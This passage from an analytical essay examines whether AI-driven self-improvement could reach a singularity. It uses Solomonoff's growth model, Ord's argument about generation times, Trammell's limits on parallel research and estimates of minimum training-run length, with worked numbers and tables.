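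Electricity sets a similar limit. If chips do 1.4 times as much computation per watt each year, the same growth in computing takes about 70 times as much power after five years. A data centre also needs memory chips, cooling and a grid connection, and extra processors are useless until all of these are in place. Local opposition is another obstacle in the United States, where developers have cancelled $85 billion of data centre projects in the last three years.

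None of these limits is permanent, and AI could help relax each of them by designing more efficient chips or finding cheaper ways to generate power. But on a path to a singularity, the stock of computers would have to double in weeks and then in days. If a new chip factory takes three years to build, only two rounds of construction fit into six years.

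## Time as a cost: steps that cannot be run in parallel

Building a chip factory takes years, however much money and labour a company has. Ray Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), one of the first mathematical models of runaway self-improvement, left such delays out. It assumed that AI scientists would make computing cheaper, which would in turn pay for more AI scientists. In Ord's simplified version, which is the series Hutter quotes from Yudkowsky, computing speed doubles in two years, then in one year, then in six months and so on, reaching a singularity after four years.

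Solomonoff's own model counts scientists instead of measuring their speed. The size of the computer science community, including AI, is c, and the computing power that a dollar buys is x. Both start at 1 and follow

dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

R is yearly spending on AI scientists, and A is set so that x doubles every four years if the community stays at its starting size. If R = 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys as much capacity as the whole human community has, and c becomes infinite after about four and a half years. With a hundredth of that spending, c becomes infinite after a little over 21 years. Solomonoff took this to mean that the equations would stop holding before c became infinite, and predicted growth of at least 100-fold instead.

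Neither version puts a lower limit on how long an improvement takes. Suppose that no doubling in the simplified version can take less than a month. The first five still take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, or about 3.9 years in total. The sixth should take about three weeks but takes a month, and so does every later one. Growth settles into an exponential of 12 doublings a year, and the singularity disappears. Other limits give:

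| Shortest possible doubling | Growth becomes exponential after | Doublings a year from then on | Computing speed after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3.5 years | 2 | 64 times |
| 3 months | 3.75 years | 4 | 512 times |
| 1 month | 3.9 years | 12 | 262,000 times |
| 1 week | 4.0 years | 52 | about 10<sup>18</sup> times |
| None | Never | No limit | Infinite after four years |

Any limit at all rules out the singularity, but its length makes an enormous difference to what happens in the fifth year.

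### Why larger steps can't replace shorter ones

Ord argues that all real self-improvement loops move in steps, because a new AI system can't help with research until it is finished. Audio feedback between a microphone and a speaker also builds up in steps. If they are 30 metres apart, the volume rises about every tenth of a second, as the sound completes another trip. Those steps are so short that a smooth curve describes them well. In AI, the time for one trip round the loop, which Ord calls the generation time, may be months or years.

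The growth equation treats the generation time as zero. For example, if dA/dt = A² and A starts at 1, A becomes infinite at t = 1. If each generation instead takes one unit of time and adds A² at the end, A goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million. A still grows faster than any exponential, but it is finite at every point in time.

Ord proves that growth in steps is singular exactly when two conditions hold:

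- the generation times add up to a finite total
- the improvements add up to an infinite total

The proof is short:

1. If the generation times add up to infinity, the loop can finish only a finite number of trips before any given date. Each trip adds a finite amount, so A is still finite on that date.
2. If the improvements add up to a finite total, A can never rise by more than that total, even after infinitely many trips.
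3. If both conditions hold, A passes any given level after some finite number of trips. All the trips end before a fixed date, so A passes every level before that date.

Larger improvements can't make up for trips that stay long, because the size of the improvements makes no difference in the first step. The trips must also shrink quickly enough. If they take 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/3 year and so on, the total grows without limit, though very slowly, and there is no singularity, but if they take 1 year, 1/4 year, 1/9 year and so on, they add up to about 1.64 years. So a linear rise in the speed of the researchers isn't enough for a singularity, but a quadratic rise is. Ord credits the roboticist Hans Moravec with noticing this difference.

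One of Ord's examples multiplies A by 2<sup>A</sup> on every trip, and the nth trip takes 1/n years. Starting from 1, A passes 10<sup>619</sup> in about two years, but it never becomes infinite in finite time. In another example, the nth trip adds only 1/n to A and takes 1/n<sup>1.01</sup> years. A reaches only about 3 after two years, but it becomes infinite after about a century.

Doubling times can therefore be misleading. Suppose every trip takes a year, and successive trips multiply A by 2, 4, 16 and 256. The average doubling time halves each year, from 12 months to 6, 3 and 1.5. There can be no singularity because the trips aren't getting any shorter, even though the doubling times look like the start of Solomonoff's series. Ord suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times.

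### Ord's phases of an explosion

Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. Designing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades, and designing a better method of pretraining (a model's initial training, mostly on text) takes months. An AI agent can redesign its own scaffold, the software that gives it tools and instructions, in seconds. But such quick redesigns improve only a small part of the system, and an agent that kept rewriting its scaffold without changing the underlying model would probably soon run out of improvements.

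If generation times have a floor, Ord expects an explosion to go through these phases:

1. People do all the research, and AI improves exponentially.
2. AI takes over more of the work and shortens the generation time, so the growth rate rises. Growth is faster than exponential in this phase.
3. The generation time reaches its floor. Growth is exponential again, but at machine speed.
4. AI approaches some limit on its abilities, and growth levels off.

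The third phase is exponential only if each trip improves AI by the same percentage. If each trip adds a fixed amount, growth becomes linear. Ord finds a fixed percentage plausible, but it would be a coincidence if the rising difficulty of research and the growing workforce balanced exactly. If returns to research, r, are still above 1 when the generation time reaches its floor, each trip should bring a larger percentage gain than the last. Growth would keep accelerating, though it couldn't reach a singularity. If r is below 1, growth would start to slow before AI was near any limit.

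Ord also warns that the process could be unsafe or unmanageable even without a singularity. If automation made research ten times as fast and the speed then stayed constant, the shape of the curve wouldn't change, but each year would bring a decade of progress. At that speed, the seven years of progress from GPT-2 to the models of 2026 would take about eight months. A company six months behind the leader would be five years behind at the old pace. Safety research and public debate would have to keep up, though most of the people involved would still work at human speed.

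### How much research can happen at once

A company with millions of AI researchers can also try to shorten the loop by doing more of the research in parallel. Trammell argues that this has a limit, which standard growth models leave out. Two identical factories make twice as many goods as one, but two teams that do identical research produce the same idea, which is worth little more than if one team had produced it. Extra researchers help only if someone can divide the work into different tasks and combine the results.

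Jones's equation allows for some of this waste through λ, the exponent on research labour. If λ is 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers make progress ten times as fast. The equation sets no limit on this speedup, so a trillion times as many would make progress a million times as fast. Trammell thinks the lack of a limit is implausible. However many of today's engineers join a robot factory, they can't double its productivity in ten minutes, because they need several rounds of designing, building and testing.

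Trammell therefore adds another quantity, parallelization technology, which covers everything that lets researchers divide, coordinate and combine their work. One example is Anthropic's software for running teams of AI agents. Effective research is the smaller of two numbers, the research labour available and the amount that this technology can put to use. The work supply W therefore has a cap, although better technology can raise it. There are three cases:

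- If the cap rises at least as fast as research labour, the standard models are right.
- If it rises more slowly than labour but faster than the technological frontier, which determines how hard further progress is, an explosion still happens but takes longer.
- If it rises only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once, but growth doesn't keep accelerating.

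To get a rough idea of the sizes involved, suppose that the supply of AI researchers is proportional to software quality, A, while the number a company can use at once rises as A<sup>p</sup>. Putting this cap into Jones's equation makes growth singular only if p is above 1/r. With the values from Chan and colleagues' seventeen-month example, that threshold is 0.72. If the cap applies from the start and the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the results are:

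| p | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for nine doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% shorter | 17 months |
| 0.8 | 7% shorter | 30 months |
| 0.72 | About the same | 41 months |
| 0.5 | 24% longer | 9 years |
| 0 | About twice as long | 200 years |

So a cap that rises only a little more slowly than labour can turn an explosion into ordinary growth. Hardly anyone has studied how fast the cap rises in practice. Trammell thinks people have usually been short of researchers rather than ways to use them. If so, historical data would contain little evidence about the cap. He still expects automation to produce a technological explosion, but thinks the usual evidence is a poor guide to when it will happen.

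### Experiments that take time and researchers who think alike

Trammell names two bottlenecks in AI research. The first is serial depth, meaning that some computations can't start until others have finished. A company with more chips can run more experiments side by side, but each experiment takes as long as before unless the chips or methods get faster.

The LessWrong post *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* describes an imaginary AI company with the same total computing power as a real one, but far fewer researchers and much less time. It argues that anyone who expects much less progress from this company should also expect much more progress from a company with many researchers who think much faster than people. This argument is good for thinking time but weaker for experiments. If a project alternates between a week of thinking and a week of running an experiment,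 researchers who think 50 times as fast can only cut the total time roughly in half.

The second bottleneck is coordination. A million researchers need a million different useful tasks, and they have to learn from one another's results. AI systems have a big advantage because new copies start with everything the original knows and can share code and records immediately. Trammell expects this to raise the cap a great deal, but only once. However, copies of one model tend to have the same blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to develop quantum mechanics than Einstein and Bohr did. He expects that developers will eventually be able to make AI teams more diverse than human ones.

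Solomonoff suggested another way around this problem in an afterthought to the 1985 essay. Two scientists can exchange only what they can put into words, but the parts of one large machine can share everything, so a machine n times as large might be much more than n times as productive. If so, a company could avoid much of the coordination problem by running fewer, larger minds. Solomonoff had no measurements to support this, and larger minds would still have to wait for their experiments to finish.

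Trammell proposes an experiment to measure the coordination limit. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as making a small language model called NanoGPT train more efficiently, and compare how much progress each group makes in a fixed time. They would look for the group size at which extra agents mostly repeat one another's work, then test how much that size changes with better coordination tools. Starting every group from the same program would help separate the effect of duplicated work from the exhaustion of easy ideas. The experiment should give a useful estimate of the limit, but it would reveal little about delays in training large models because NanoGPT is so small.

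### How short a training run can get

Epoch AI finds that the training time of leading language models has grown by about 40% a year since 2020, even though algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year. Developers have evidently used these gains to train better models instead of finishing sooner.

There is an economic reason to expect this trend to stop. A developer who starts later has less time before a given deadline but can use better chips and algorithms. If these improve at a continuous rate g, a run of length T provides effective computing power proportional to Te<sup>−gT</sup>, which is greatest when T = 1/g. *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"*, a LessWrong post, puts g at 0.281 a year for hardware alone, so the longest sensible run is 42.6 months. Epoch AI also counts improvements in algorithms and gets about nine months. Training runs would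 reach that limit around 2027 if current trends continue.

By the same formula, the best run length falls to about a month if algorithms improve ten times as fast, and to about three days if they improve a hundred times as fast. Faster progress would shorten the loop, which is what a singularity requires. But the same LessWrong post found that the lengths of past runs don't support Epoch AI's account of how developers choose them, although nearly all of Epoch AI's upper limits fit the data. The formula also assumes a developer can use any amount of computing power in any length of time.

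In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson argues that retraining would delay an explosion without preventing it. His central estimate is that software must double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. Developers could use a sixth doubling to halve the length of training runs, by training an equally capable model with half the computation. The whole loop would then take half as long after six doublings instead of five.

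The delay is longer if full automation arrives suddenly, while runs are still long. In one version of Davidson's model, progress speeds up faster, doubling its pace with every three doublings of software. The singularity then comes after 5 months without retraining, 10 months if the first run takes 30 days, and 16 months if it takes 100 days. But the model treats retraining as a continuous process that can speed up forever, so it leaves out the floor that Ord expects.

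Eth and Davidson make a similar argument in their Forethought report. If algorithms become 30 times as efficient, a company can use a factor of three to shorten the training run and the remaining factor of ten to train a better model. Repeating this would cut a two-month run to 20 days, then to about 7 days, 2 days and 18 hours. Even infinitely many runs would take only three months in total, so this loop passes Ord's test. But those four reductions require an 810,000-fold improvement in software. If software can improve by only 6 orders of magnitude, the low end of Davidson and Houlden's range, it would be near its limit while a run still took 18 hours.

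Reducing computation also doesn't necessarily reduce the number of steps that have to happen in order. If a run has a million steps and takes 90 days, each step takes about eight seconds. To finish the run in a day, each step would have to take less than a tenth of a second. Spreading each step over more chips helps only until the chips spend most of their time exchanging results. Davidson acknowledges that retraining could slow an explosion much more if training can't be parallelized well enough.

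Faster chips would shorten every step, but most recent gains in computing power have come from doing more operations at once. The clock speed of ordinary processors has risen little since the mid-2000s. Designing and manufacturing faster chips is also one of the slowest loops, so chips are unlikely to shorten the generation time quickly.

Better algorithms could help sooner. The AI company Magic reports in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open-weight system, with about 50 times less computation. A reduction of that size could cut a 90-day run to under two days if the remaining work could be run in parallel equally well. Magic instead trained a model with ten times as much computation and got better results. A company with close competitors has good reason to do the same, although shorter runs would become more attractive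 if models became outdated within weeks.

### Improvements between training runs

Developers can also improve a model without repeating its pretraining. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, OpenAI's o3 has a capability score of 149, compared with 127 for GPT-4o, although the two had about the same pretraining loss. Reinforcement learning produced much of the difference. The blog post *Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs* tested what models knew about recent events and estimated that all of Anthropic's models from Opus 4.7 onwards came from a single pretraining run that ended around December 2025.

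This is good evidence that pretraining doesn't set a firm minimum for the generation time. It is less clear whether later training could sustain a loop by itself. OpenAI released o3 eleven months after GPT-4o, so this route wasn't especially quick the first time. A large gain from one new method also doesn't show that similar gains would continue. Anthropic and OpenAI still pretrain new models, which suggests they expect to need them.

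The loop also includes the work before the final run. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) lists experiments at various sizes, the production of artificial data and the training of models that companies never release. If one loop takes a year and the final run takes three months of it, cutting the run to one day still leaves about nine months. Companies can overlap some of this work, but they can't use an experiment's result before the experiment finishes.

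A floor of about a month therefore seems more plausible than one of a few minutes, at least while AI depends on large experiments. This would rule out a singularity, but an intelligence explosion could still be fast. With a floor of one month and one doubling of software per trip, covering the 6 to 16 orders of magnitude that Davidson and Houlden estimate would take between 20 months and four and a half years. With four doublings per trip, it would take 5 to 14 months.
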